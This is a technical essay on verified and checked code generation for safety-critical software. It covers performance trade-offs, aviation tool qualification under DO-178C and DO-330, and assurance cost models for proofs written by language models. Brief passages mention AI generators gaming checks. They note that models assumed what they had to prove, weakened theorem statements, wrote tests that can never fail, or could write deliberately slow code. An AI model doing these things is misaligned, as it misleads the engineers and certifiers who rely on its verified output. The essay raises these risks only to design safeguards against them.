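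In 2009, Leroy compared the speed of code compiled by CompCert and by GCC 4.0.1, using 17 small programs on a PowerPC processor. The results varied widely. Compared with GCC at -O2, CompCert's code took 54 per cent longer for the AES cipher and 30 per cent less time for an interpreter. Both compilers have changed since, and Leroy thought the test set too small for firm conclusions. But some safety-critical projects turn optimisation off because they don't trust the compiler. A verified compiler would have made their programs faster, since CompCert's code ran more than twice as fast as unoptimised GCC code.

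### Where speed and features are lost

A slow method often has a simpler invariant. Suppose a program must decide whether a sorted list contains two entries that add up to t. It can try every pair in two nested loops, and the invariant is that no pair tried so far adds up to t. A faster program puts a marker at each end of the list. If the two marked entries add up to less than t, it moves the left marker inwards, and if they add up to more, it moves the right one. Its invariant is that any pair adding up to t lies at or between the markers. This takes an extra argument to prove, because the proof must show that no move skips a pair that adds up to t. For example, if the smallest remaining entry is too small even when paired with the largest, it is too small when paired with any other remaining entry. On 100,000 entries, the nested loops may try 5 billion pairs, while the faster program tries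 fewer than 100,000.

Rinard's agent made the same kind of choice when it used slower algorithms in its proved optimisations. *P³* (2026) describes the opposite risk, that a generator commits to a program and then uses much of its budget on repairs that cannot succeed because of that choice. Its remedy is to plan the program and the proof together. This should raise the acceptance rate, but it also favours whichever program is easier to prove, unless the plan accounts for speed.

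Copying data also makes proofs easier, since nothing else can change a fresh copy. In one place, IronFleet's developers replaced a whole data structure with a modified copy instead of changing it in place. The later Verus port changes it in place, and Rust's ownership rules make that easier to prove safe. The first version of the persistent log copied each record into a temporary buffer before writing it, and was slow on small records. The developers then proved that the program could write records directly, and the log caught up with libpmemlog.

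Programmers face a similar choice with integers. A compiled Dafny program that uses unlimited integers may need a library for arbitrarily large numbers. Machine integers are faster but require the overflow proofs described earlier.

Other slowdowns come from the tools. IronFleet compiles to C#, whose runtime checks types in code that Dafny has already proved safe. Native Client's padding slowed programs by about 5 per cent. A build also runs slower if it discards every optimisation its validator rejects.

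Some verified systems also lack features. The Verus allocator has about 3,100 lines of executable code, compared with about 10,000 in mimalloc. The Verus allocator cannot resize a block or allocate more than 128 KiB at once, and it could run only 8 of mimalloc's 19 benchmarks. Its developers expect that they can add the missing features. IronFleet's systems could not recover their state from disk after a crash, and its developers said that adding this ability would take new verification techniques as well as more time.

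### Where a proof makes code faster

A proof can show that part of a program is unnecessary. ML-KEM works with numbers from 0 to 3,328 and repeatedly reduces results to that range, which takes extra arithmetic. If a program adds 19 such numbers in a 16-bit word, the total is at most 19 × 3,328 = 63,232. The word holds up to 65,535, so one reduction at the end is enough. A programmer who isn't sure of the bound might reduce after every addition.

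Ho and colleagues used proofs of this kind to remove reductions from the ML-KEM code. They also removed loops after proving that a single iteration always suffices. The same proofs exposed an error in a run-time assertion, which required an intermediate value to be less than 3,329 although it could equal 3,329.

Proofs can also replace run-time checks. Necula and Lee's packet filters ran about 25 per cent faster than filters that checked every memory access, because a certificate had already shown that the accesses were safe.

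### Adding time and memory to the specification

If a specification includes a time limit, the checker can reject programs that are too slow. In the sum loop from the first section, a programmer could add a counter that increases on every iteration, a guarantee that it never exceeds n, and the invariant that it equals k. The counter could be a *ghost* variable, which Dafny uses in the proof but leaves out of the compiled program, so it would not slow the program down. With an untrusted generator, a separate tool would have to insert the counter, because the generator could leave some steps uncounted.

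Counting iterations is only a rough measure of time, because an iteration that copies a list of a million entries takes much longer than one that adds two numbers. Leroy notes that compilation does not preserve execution time or stack use, so a limit proved for the source code may not hold for the machine code.

Proving that something eventually happens can be a lot of work, even without proving how soon. For IronRSL's protocol, the proof that the service keeps answering requests under suitable conditions has 7,869 lines, compared with 3,379 for the proof that its answers are correct. The longer proof does not limit how long an answer may take.

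A proof that a program terminates may give almost no information about how long it takes. ML-KEM fills an array with 256 random-looking numbers by generating 12-bit candidates and discarding any above 3,328. About 81 per cent pass, so the program needs about 315 candidates on average, but there is no obvious limit on how many it might discard in a row.

Ho and colleagues formalised a proof that the loop always ends. The generator repeatedly scrambles a 1,600-bit state, and no two states produce the same result, so it must eventually return to its starting state. That state contains 43 groups of three zero bytes, and each group gives two candidates equal to 0, which the loop accepts. Every full cycle therefore supplies at least 86 usable numbers, and three cycles fill the array. An agent wrote the 1,400-line proof in under an hour. However, a cycle is so long that the proof gives no practical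 limit on the loop's running time.

Embedded control software must always meet its deadlines. If a brake controller must respond every 10 milliseconds, a program that usually takes 2 but occasionally takes 12 is unacceptable, and one that always takes 6 is fine. Most of the evidence above consists of throughput and average times, which don't show whether a program always meets its deadline. A programmer can bound the running time of a program that retries by capping the number of attempts, but then the program may fail on a valid input. Ho and colleagues' version of the signature scheme ML-DSA has such a cap. They proved that it succeeds on valid inputs exactly when one of the permitted attempts would, and the chance of failure is negligible.

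Leroy suggests analysing the compiled code to find the most stack space it can need. This is fairly simple if the program has no recursion or function pointers, as is usual in critical embedded software. Engineers can also work out a worst-case running time from the machine code if every loop has a known limit, which a proved loop bound can supply. A generator could treat a failed timing analysis like any other rejection and try again.

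Measuring speed may be enough where only typical speed matters. Djinnlang's speed-up pass keeps a change only if the proofs still pass and the program runs faster on a set of test workloads. Because the proofs must still pass, a poor choice of workloads can make the program slow but not wrong. Henniger and colleagues plan to let programmers specify limits on running time, and to check these limits by proof or by benchmarks. They also warn that an untrusted model could write correct code that is deliberately slow on certain inputs, and benchmarks could easily miss those inputs.

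## What do safety standards ask of the checker, and what do they credit?

Finding bugs is reason enough for a programmer to adopt a checker, but an aircraft maker also has to convince a regulator that the checker's verdicts are reliable evidence. In civil aviation, makers and regulators work from DO-178C, a 2011 document that lists the objectives a software project must meet. In its 2017 circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to comply with its rules.

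The number of objectives depends on how much harm a software failure could cause. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, Level B covers hazardous failures, Level C major ones, Level D minor ones, and Level E those with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and Level D has 26. A typical objective is that the source code complies with the *low-level requirements*, which are detailed enough that a programmer can write the code from them alone.

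### When a tool needs qualification

*Tool qualification* is the evidence that a tool is dependable enough to take over work that people would otherwise do. A project needs it when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a step required by DO-178C and nobody verifies the tool's output. A companion document, DO-330, describes the evidence for five tool qualification levels (TQLs), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on the software and on which of three criteria the tool meets:

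| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: the tool could miss an error, and the project uses its result to cut some other step too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: the tool could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A code generator meets criterion 1, and a checker meets criterion 2 or 3. This difference makes sense because a generator's mistake puts an error in the code, while a checker's mistake does harm only if the code is also wrong.

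Frédéric Pothon, who according to AdaCore co-chaired the tool qualification subgroup for DO-178C, compares the effort of qualifying a code generator to that of developing the aircraft software itself. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that at TQL-5 a project needs no evidence about how the supplier developed the tool. The project writes *tool operational requirements*, which state what it needs the tool to do, and tests the tool against them where it will run. TQL-4 also calls for requirements that describe every function of the tool, and for a check that the tool meets them.

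The same checker can fall under either criterion 2 or criterion 3. Suppose an analyser proves that a program never overflows. If the proof replaces only a reviewer's search for overflows in the source code, criterion 3 applies. If the engineers also drop some of their tests because of the proof, criterion 2 applies, and on Level A or B software the analyser needs TQL-4. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several filters to catch each error, and here the engineers use the tool's result to justify removing one.

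### An unqualified generator with a qualified checker

DO-330 includes guidance on using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. Suppose a language model writes a Level A function that limits the command to an aircraft's elevator to between −25 and 25 degrees. The project could proceed as follows:

1. Engineers write the low-level requirement and restate it as a formal specification. Someone reviews the specification against the requirement.
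2. The model writes the function and its annotations. It needs no qualification, because the project will verify its output.
3. A deductive verifier accepts or rejects the function. It adds nothing to the aircraft's software, so if the project uses it only to verify source code, TQL-5 is enough. Relying on the generator's output without verifying it would have required TQL-1.
4. Other tools and reviewers cover the source code objectives that the verifier does not, such as the coding standard, traceability to requirements, worst-case running time and stack use.
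5. The team compiles the function and tests it as usual.

Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, examines several versions of this arrangement, most of them with a second code generator as part of the checker. He reports that projects have used the approach successfully for simple output, even in very large amounts, such as configuration files and databases. Translating a design model into source code usually takes several checking tools plus manual review. (These are his own views. The aviation software forum that discussed his proposal could not agree on it.)

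Writing the checker's operational requirements is part of the difficulty. For a conventional generator, Pothon suggests requirements of the form "report an error if the code for this model element is not exactly this sequence". A language model may write the same function differently each time, so a project would have to specify what the code does instead. Such a requirement suits a deductive verifier better than a tool that compares text.

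The project must also show that a single fault could not affect both the generator and the checker. Separate development teams or different technical approaches can provide this independence, but shared libraries undermine it. A compiler like Axon would have trouble showing independence because one coding agent wrote both the optimisations and the checker, although a Lean proof covers that checker. The checker's configuration matters too. Some models in the Verus experiments assumed what they had to prove, so whatever detects such assumptions is part of the checker and needs the same evidence.

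TQL-5 may be too weak for this kind of generator. TQL-5 tests show that a tool meets its operational requirements in normal use. BCF's certificate checker would probably have passed them, since it handled ordinary certificates well. The checker's flaws mattered when researchers built certificates to exploit them. A model that retries until something passes, or that developers have trained on the checker's verdicts, is more likely to find such flaws than a conventional generator with a fixed set of templates.

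A project also gets less credit for checking a generator's output than for using a qualified generator. A generator's qualification can include tests on a representative set of inputs, and DO-330 describes conditions under which these tests can replace the low-level tests that the project would otherwise repeat for every software version. Nobody has done this qualification testing for an unqualified generator, so Pothon limits the credit for checking its output to source code objectives and allows no reduction in testing.

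### What a proof can count towards

A project can also reduce testing by proving properties of the program itself, under conditions set by DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. According to *Relation to safety standards*, an overview by AbsInt, the company that sells Astrée, an analysis counts as formal only if it is sound, meaning that it "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true".

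The project has to justify that its notations have a precise mathematical meaning, that each analysis method is sound, and that each assumption holds. In the elevator example, the proof may assume that the sensor reading lies between −90 and 90. If a broken sensor can return 400, the proof does not apply to that case, however reliable the verifier is.

With this justification, a proof can show that source code is accurate and consistent, including that it has no overflows or uninitialised variables. It can also help show that the compiled program meets its low-level requirements and handles abnormal inputs, which projects usually show by testing. *DO-333 Case Studies*, available from NASA, applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to one flight guidance system as an illustration, without attempting a complete certification.

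A proof about source code counts for the compiled program only if the project shows that compilation preserves the proved property. Aviation projects seldom qualify their compilers. They test the compiled program, which also checks the compiler's output. If a proof replaces those tests, nothing checks that output any more. A project could address this with a validated translation, as for seL4, a verified compiler, or a proof about the machine code, like the one for xv6.

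Some testing on the target machine is still necessary. AbsInt gives transient hardware faults and incorrect interrupt handling as examples of problems that require it, and a proof about a function in isolation covers neither. Running time and stack use depend on the compiled code and the processor, so separate analyses or measurements must bound them.

DO-333 also changes the rules on *coverage*, which in testing is the share of the code that the tests execute. If the tests never reach some lines, either a test is missing or no requirement calls for those lines. A proof already covers every input, so the project has to look for gaps in other ways, by showing that its requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing extra. A proof shows only that the code meets its specification. The program that returned |x| + |y| for "the larger of x and y" would pass the verifier, and only a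 review of the specification would reveal that a requirement was missing.

### Why false rejections do not count

The Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS) describes tool qualification as "merely a check" that a tool neither introduces errors nor masks them. A checker that rejects correct code does neither. Pothon lists tool failures that have no effect on safety, including a generator that crashes and one whose output does not compile. Like a false rejection, these failures leave the project without software, which is inconvenient but does not endanger an aircraft.

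This scheme sets no maximum rate of false rejections, so a project can qualify a checker that rejects half of all correct programs, provided that it meets its operational requirements. The project then pays for engineers to rewrite the rejected code, add annotations, or meet the objective for that code by review or testing instead. False rejections can still affect safety indirectly if engineers get used to false alarms and dismiss a real one, or introduce a fault while rewriting correct code.

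### Can a qualified checker change?

Suppose a supplier improves a checker so that it accepts loops it used to reject. The project qualified the old version, so the improvement raises the question of whether the evidence still holds. Pothon describes DO-330's rules for three situations:

- If the version, the operational requirements and the environment are all the same, and the new use needs no stricter TQL, the project can reuse the earlier evidence.
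- If only the environment changes, for example through a new workstation, the user can assess the effect without the supplier's help.
- If the tool itself changes, an impact analysis must identify what to verify again.

The FAA circular has a similar rule for TQL-5 tools that projects qualified under the previous edition of the standard. A qualified checker can therefore change, but every new version needs new evidence. At TQL-5 this may be little more than an analysis and another run of existing tests, while at TQL-4 the supplier must also update its development evidence. Projects have another reason to keep one version until they finish, because an updated solver may time out on proofs that used to succeed.

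Because the generator does not need to be qualified, a team can switch to a better language model every month and get a higher acceptance rate from the same checker. Certificates allow the same freedom in proof search, since an unqualified solver can find a proof that a small, stable checker replays. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a study, led by the avionics company Rockwell Collins from 2014 to 2016, in which researchers prepared a qualification package for a model checker called Kind 2. They also tried having Kind 2 produce certificates for a separate proof checker, which would be qualified in its place. *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, by Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues, concludes that this second approach was feasible, but the qualification was a simulation and no aircraft depended on it.

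A soundness proof helps qualify a checker only at some levels. The FAA circular provides for using the formal methods supplement in developing tools at TQL-1 to TQL-4. TQL-5 requires no development evidence, so a proved checker like Keel has little formal advantage there over an unproved one that passes the same tests. If a project did use a proof to qualify a checker at TQL-4, the proof assistant would also need qualification, at TQL-5, because the worst it could do is fail to detect an error.

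### Cars, railways and factories

ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, assigns a tool a *tool confidence level* (TCL) based on whether a malfunction could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch that malfunction. TCL1, which requires no qualification, applies if a malfunction could do neither or if later steps are very likely to catch the tool's errors. TCL2 and TCL3 apply as detection becomes less likely. A code generator followed by a sound checker can therefore be TCL1, but the checker may be TCL3 if nothing after it would reveal an error it missed.

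At TCL2 and TCL3, the project chooses among four kinds of evidence: experience with the tool, an assessment of how its supplier developed it, validation by testing, and development to a safety standard. The recommended choice depends on how dangerous a failure of the vehicle function would be. The toolmaker TASKING's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations* (2026) explains that many projects outside aviation use tools certified by an inspection body such as TÜV. Aviation does not accept such a certificate in place of DO-330 qualification, which each project must carry out for its own use of the tool.

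The industrial standard IEC 61508 and the railway standard EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128, divide tools into three classes. T1 tools cannot affect the executable code, T2 tools may miss a defect, and T3 tools produce output that can end up in the executable. For a T3 tool such as a compiler, the railway rules call for evidence either that its output conforms to its specification or that the project detects failures in the output, and a checked generator fits the second option.

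### Generators and checkers with a record

| Tool | Role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SCADE's code generator, KCG | Generator | Projects have qualified it for aircraft software up to Level A |
| CompCert | Generator with a correctness proof | Used under the nuclear standard IEC 60880 for software that controls emergency diesel generators |
| Astrée | Checker | Its supplier offers kits of evidence for DO-330 qualification |
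| SPARK's prover | Checker | A DO-178C project would qualify it for its own use; SHOLIS was developed under a British defence standard |
| Simulink's verification tools | Checkers | Their supplier offers qualification kits for specific versions |

SCADE is the main precedent for qualifying the generator, and its restricted language makes qualification easier because each construct has a defined translation. A user of CompCert still needs evidence for the parts outside its proof, such as the assembler. Astrée reached zero alarms on one Airbus program, but that result does not qualify it for other projects.

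The Simulink tools are the closest commercial example of a checked generator. MathWorks' *DO Qualification Kit (for DO-178 and DO-254)* covers tools that check, among other things, whether generated code is consistent with its source model. MathWorks stresses that the kit does not "prequalify" anything and that the user remains responsible.

### Code from language models

The FAA's 2017 circular has no special rule for code written by a language model. Under the ordinary rules, the model is a criterion 1 tool unless the project verifies its output, and qualifying it looks infeasible. DO-330 calls for a qualified tool to be deterministic, giving the same output for the same input, and nobody can write requirements that describe everything a general-purpose model does. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, calls such qualification "currently not feasible"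 and recommends recording which items a model produced and whether a person has reviewed them. His company sells software for this purpose. He also warns about models that write both code and tests, giving the example of a test that can never fail because it gets its expected answer by calling the function under test.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency writes, in a paper on the website of the UN aviation agency ICAO, that AI can create different assurance challenges from conventional software. Requirements may not fully describe behaviour that a system has learned from data, and a model update may change how the system behaves. These concerns are about AI systems in general. For a language model that only writes code, a checker eases both, because the requirements describe the code rather than the model, and the output of every new model goes through the same check.

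Most of the European work concerns AI that runs on board or in operations, such as a neural network that recognises a runway, rather than AI that writes conventional code. EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI, from November 2025, covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that generative AI will come later. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. The standards body EUROCAE is writing ED-324 for aeronautical products that implement AI, and had set June 2026 as the target for a draft.

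Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of work for 2024 to 2027, alongside the rules for AI in aviation systems.

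## Is checked generation cheap enough for safety-critical projects to adopt?

DO-178C lets an aircraft maker replace some tests with proofs, so the case for adopting checked generation depends on how the checkability tax compares with the cost of the tests and reviews that a checker makes unnecessary.

### What conventional assurance costs

Published figures are few and rough, and many are old. The table gives them in dollars, without adjusting for inflation.

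| What the figure covers | Date | Cost per line of code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firmware, whole project | 2009 | $20–40 |
| Level D aircraft software | quoted in 2018 | $16–40 |
| Level A aircraft software | quoted in 2018 | $83–333 |
| DO-178 certification (a vendor's figure) | about 2018 | $25–100 |
| seL4, including its proof and new proof tools | 2014 | $362 |
| A second kernel like seL4 (an estimate) | 2014 | $127 |
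| High-assurance security evaluation | about 2006 | $1,000 |

The firmware figure is from Ganssle's *Getting it Right*, and the certification figure is from Synopsys, which sells analysis tools. *Cost of highly safety critical software* (Koopman, 2018) quotes an aviation report in which a person completes 3 to 12 lines a day at Level A, 8 to 20 at Level B, 15 to 40 at Level C and 25 to 64 at Level D. The table converts the Level A and Level D rates to costs by assuming that a person-day costs $1,000.

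These numbers are uncertain. Solcept, an engineering company, notes that what appears to be the same report relies on industry averages of unknown origin. Solcept also lists estimates by the consultant V. Hilderman, who says that moving from Level D to Level B multiplies the cost by 1.3 to 1.5, whereas Koopman's ranges imply a factor of about three.

Verification takes most of the money at the higher levels. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, in *Formalise to automate* (2018), put it at about 70 per cent of the cost of developing avionics software at Airbus, and rising. Moy and Ledinot, in *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013), report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development, or 88 per cent of the total. Much of this work is manual. In Airbus's older process, an engineer reads the pseudo-code for a function and works out test inputs and expected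 outputs by hand, then a colleague reviews the tests.

None of these sources gives a separate cost for measuring test coverage. The 70 per cent is also far more than a proof could save, because a project with a proof about its source code would still need integration testing and timing analysis.

### Where the $1,000 rule comes from

The figure of $1,000 a line is for security, not safety. Engineers often quote it as the cost of reaching EAL6, the sixth of seven levels in Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. Trustworthy Systems uses it to estimate that a traditional evaluation of seL4 would have cost about $8.7 million. However, it has weak support as a general rule, because it seems to come from one company's estimate for one product. In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), Heiser attributes it to Green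 Hills, which had estimated the full cost of its own high-assurance microkernel about ten years earlier.

seL4's cost is better documented. Klein et al. calculate $362 a line in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, from 22.7 person-years for the kernel and its proof. They expected a similar kernel to take 8 person-years, or $127 a line. At 220 working days a year, that is about five lines a day, which falls inside Koopman's range for Level A. The comparison favours seL4 in one respect, because its total includes no certification paperwork.

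Heiser estimated in 2016 that seL4 cost two to three times as much as ordinary software, while his colleagues Klein et al. (2017) say about five times. The difference seems to come from what each counts. Heiser leaves out the 9 person-years spent on proof tools and libraries, and compares the remaining 13.7 with the roughly 6 person-years spent on Pistachio, an unverified kernel, which gives 13.7 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.3. If we include the tools, and use the 4 person-years that a standard estimating program predicts for a kernel of this size, the ratio is 22.7 ÷ 4 ≈ 5.7.

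Heiser hoped to close the remaining gap within a few years using Cogent, a restricted language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C matches the source. His group verified two operations of a file system written in Cogent, using 500 lines of Cogent and 7,500 lines of proof. This took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. But file systems written in Cogent used about twice as much processor time as handwritten ones for the same throughput. Heiser also warned against drawing strong conclusions from such small pieces of code.

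### A simple cost model

All of these totals come from projects in which people wrote the proofs. If a language model writes them, the cost of getting one piece of code accepted has two parts:

cost per task = g + q × h

The average cost per task is g + qh, where g is the machine cost of generating and checking, q is the share of tasks the model leaves unproved, and h is the cost of having a person finish one of those. On VeruSAGE-Bench, a set of proof tasks from real Rust systems, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $13.65 a task and left 6 per cent unproved. If an expert needs a day to finish each unproved task, at an assumed $1,000 a day, the average is 13.65 + 0.06 × 1,000, or about $74.

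The next table applies the model to four sets of results from Yang and colleagues, with three assumed costs for the expert.

| Generator and setting | Machine cost | Left over | Total if h = $200 | h = $1,000 | h = $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, lemma statements supplied | $13.65 | 6% | $26 | $74 | $314 |
| Opus 4.5, lemma statements withheld | $52 | 13% | $78 | $182 | $702 |
| Opus 4.5, withheld, hardest project | $96 | 59% | $214 | $686 | $3,046 |
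| GPT-5, custom agent, statements supplied | $0.52 | 44% | $89 | $441 | $2,201 |

The expert's time makes up most of the cost in nearly every case. In the $74 example it accounts for $60, so halving the price of the model would save $7 a task, while halving the share of tasks left for the expert would save $30. The cheapest model is therefore seldom the best buy. GPT-5 costs a twenty-sixth as much per task as Opus, but Opus is cheaper overall once a leftover task costs more than about $35 to finish.

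A better model will reduce the cost of human work by less than it reduces the share of tasks left to people, because the tasks it still fails on are the hardest ones. On the hardest project, the Anvil controller, the developers' own proofs averaged 75 lines per task, not counting the proofs of helper lemmas. At the seL4 team's rate of writing Isabelle, that is about a day's work, so $1,000 may be too low for the tasks that Opus could not do.

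### If the proof fails, test the function

An expert does not have to finish every proof, because Airbus's process lets a project either prove each function or test it to the usual coverage standard. Switching a function between the two requires no change to its design documents. If the checker wrongly rejects a function, the project can test it instead, and the only added cost compared with not using a checker is the wasted attempt.

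Suppose that testing and reviewing a function in the conventional way costs T, and that writing its formal specification costs s more than writing an informal requirement. Trying the proof first costs s + g + qT on average. This is less than T whenever

T > (s + g) ÷ (1 − q)

With Opus's results on the ordinary tasks and s = $500, the threshold is 513.65 ÷ 0.94, or about $546. On the hardest project it is 596 ÷ 0.41, or about $1,450. By Koopman's figures, a 30-line function at Level A takes 2.5 to 10 person-days. If verification takes 70 per cent of that time, it costs between $1,750 and $7,000. Unit testing and code review are only part of verification, but at the upper end of the range they could cost more than either threshold.

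These thresholds are optimistic because some benchmark tasks are lemmas rather than whole functions, and a function may depend on several lemmas. If each function needs five tasks and each task fails independently 6 per cent of the time, about 27 per cent of functions (1 − 0.94⁵) will have a gap. In practice failures cluster, so the share would probably be smaller.

### What the model leaves out

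VeruSAGE-Bench starts from specifications that people wrote, and it proves each piece of code once. A real project also pays for specifications, for new proofs when the code changes, and for qualifying the tools. A fuller version of the model is

cost per unit = s + (1 + r)(g + qh) + F ÷ N

where r is the number of times the proof has to be redone, F is the fixed cost of qualifying the tools and training people, and N is the number of units that share it. Suppose that s is $500, each proof is redone four times, and F is $200,000 for a project with 2,000 units. The cost per unit is then 500 + 368 + 100, or $968, of which the model's computing time makes up $68. With only 200 units, the fixed cost rises to $1,000 a unit and the total to $1,868. All of these inputs except g and q are assumptions, but the machine cost stays small for any plausible values.

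Assuming that each proof must be redone from scratch is pessimistic, since most repairs to the xv6 proof needed little agent time. Yang and colleagues worry more about repeated costs, and consider it unlikely that developers in general will pay tens or hundreds of dollars to verify a function every time somebody edits it. They also found that costs may rise steeply when an agent has to work in a whole repository rather than in a single prepared file.

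Projects can also reduce the fixed cost. Qualification under DO-178C applies to a tool with particular settings on a particular kind of machine, and documenting every combination by hand is expensive. Airbus's build system tracks which combinations are already qualified and runs the qualification tests automatically when a new one appears.

The cost of writing specifications depends on how much of that work a project already does. Airbus engineers had always written low-level requirements, in pseudo-code detailed enough to list every procedure call, so the new process mainly changed the notation. A team that writes no such documents would have to pay for all of the specification work.

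### What aircraft makers have saved

Airbus has the longest published record. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues date its use of formal verification in avionics development to 2001. In 2004 Airbus listed the conditions for wider use, including that ordinary avionics developers could operate the tools and that the investment paid off early.

Moy and Ledinot report that by 2013 Airbus had replaced some unit testing on the A400M military transport and the A380 and A350 airliners with *unit proof*, the deductive verification of single C functions. Engineers also analyse the compiled program to show that the compiler preserved what they had proved. The gain over unit testing came mainly in maintenance, when engineers can rerun the proofs automatically. Moy works for AdaCore, which sells SPARK, but one of his co-authors, Hervé Delseny, works at Airbus. Their article gives no figure for Airbus's saving.

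Brahmi and colleagues reported in 2018 that Airbus wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent. Proof could handle about 90 per cent of the code, and about 90 per cent of the proofs ran automatically once somebody had written the loop invariants. If the difficult proofs are spread evenly, roughly 81 per cent of the code needed no proof work beyond invariants. Assembly code and unusual C still went to testing. Brahmi and colleagues had not reached the 75 per cent target, but they were confident of a 50 per cent reduction on two medium-sized projects, though they had made no definite measurements.

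Dassault Aviation used proof for a different task, showing that abnormal inputs cannot break the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. A tool generates the C code from diagrams, in units of about 50,000 lines. An abstract interpreter proved 85 per cent of a few hundred assertions, and a deductive verifier handled the rest. An expert took about a month to set this up. The manual analysis it replaced had taken about a month for every release, so Dassault saved about a person-month on each release after the first. Moy and Ledinot point out that Dassault had never tested these properties, so the saving is in human analysis and cannot be compared with the cost of testing.

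Collins Aerospace took a more cautious approach, using formal methods to automate peer reviews and generate test cases, so the certification evidence still takes its usual form. By the count in HCSS's *Automating Avionics Certification activities using Formal Methods* (2019), 42 of the 69 objectives for the most critical software concern verification and validation.

The evidence for SPARK and SCADE is mainly that people keep using them. SPARK's users include the British air traffic control project iFACTS and NVIDIA's firmware team. Chapman's proof rates show that the tools cope with large programs, but they don't measure savings. Ansys, which sells SCADE, advertises that its qualified code generators reduce testing costs but doesn't say by how much. SCADE also competes with checked generation, since its users pay for a generator they can trust instead of checking its output. That may be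 better value for a company with a stable modelling language and a lot of code to generate.

### Setbacks and withdrawals

Some organisations have abandoned verification or certification efforts, and the clearest case is a certifier, the US National Security Agency. In 2010 it concluded that validating separation kernels, which are small kernels that isolate programs from one another, was infeasible on ordinary commercial hardware because of the hardware's complexity. According to Heiser's *Verification and seL4* (2023), the agency then withdrew its support for the security requirements it had written for such kernels and stopped certifying products at EAL5 and above. A supplier that had invested in reaching those levels lost the customer for its evidence. The Thales team that tried to bring 300,000 lines of Ada into SPARK in five person-days also stopped before finishing. Airbus's shortfall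 shows that even a company with long experience can overestimate the savings.

### What remains hard

Verifying a safety-critical system can lengthen its guaranteed response time. Klein et al. calculated that seL4 might take up to 481 microseconds to respond to an interrupt, though the longest delay they observed was 95. They found that an unverified version could lower the guaranteed limit to about 60 microseconds, compared with 41 for QNX, a commercial real-time system. To do this, the kernel would have to pause in the middle of long operations, and each pause would need additional invariants, most of them hard to prove. The team therefore accepted slower guaranteed responses. The difference would not matter for a system with a 10-millisecond deadline, but one with a 100-microsecond deadline could not use the verified kernel.

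Concurrency adds work to both specifications and proofs. The VeruSAGE figures probably understate this extra work, because the benchmark leaves out a Verus feature that developers use to reason about threads sharing memory. The xv6 proof handles several processor cores, but it took two experts 102 days.

Tools can bound rounding errors in some floating-point programs, but writing assertions about numerical library functions at Dassault required someone who understood both the control model and abstract interpretation. Few people understand both, and few can write a good specification for a concurrent system. Language models have not yet removed this shortage. Yang and colleagues have no evidence that Opus 4.5 can break a project's overall goal into the right specification for each function.

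Certifiers also have little experience with proofs written by AI, and none of the large ones, such as the proof for xv6, had to satisfy a certification authority. In principle this should matter less than it seems, since the checker replays the proof whoever wrote it. But the agents tend to weaken theorem statements, and a certifier would want to know how the project detects this.

### Where checking already pays

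Several features of safety-critical software favour checking. The programs are often small and already avoid many of the constructs that make proofs difficult. Testing is expensive, and a project repeats much of it for every release. If the checker rejects correct code, this costs the project money before release but does not make the software less safe.

Checking is most clearly worthwhile for run-time errors in control code generated from diagrams, where Astrée reached zero alarms on an Airbus program. It was worthwhile there even before language models could write proofs.

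Sequential C, Ada or Rust functions at Levels A and B are the next best candidates, if the project writes detailed requirements anyway and expects many releases. Airbus's experience suggests that proof can replace unit tests for most such functions, with testing for the rest. Under the cost model, language models probably strengthen the case for these functions by writing the invariants and routine lemmas. No aircraft maker in these sources has published a saving from using them this way.

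A full proof can be worth a high cost per line for small components that many products share, because each new user adds little to the total cost. Isolation kernels and cryptographic libraries are the main examples. Ho and colleagues' figure of a few dollars per line for proofs of cryptographic code is lower than even Ganssle's figure for ordinary firmware, but it excludes the cost of writing the code and the specification.

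Full functional proof is still hard to justify for Level D software, which costs little more to develop conventionally than ordinary firmware. It is also hard to justify for programs that will have only one release and for large bodies of old code written without a checker in mind. Concurrent systems with tight deadlines have the most to gain from proof, because tests so easily miss their faults, but no project described here has proved both correct results and tight response times for such a system.
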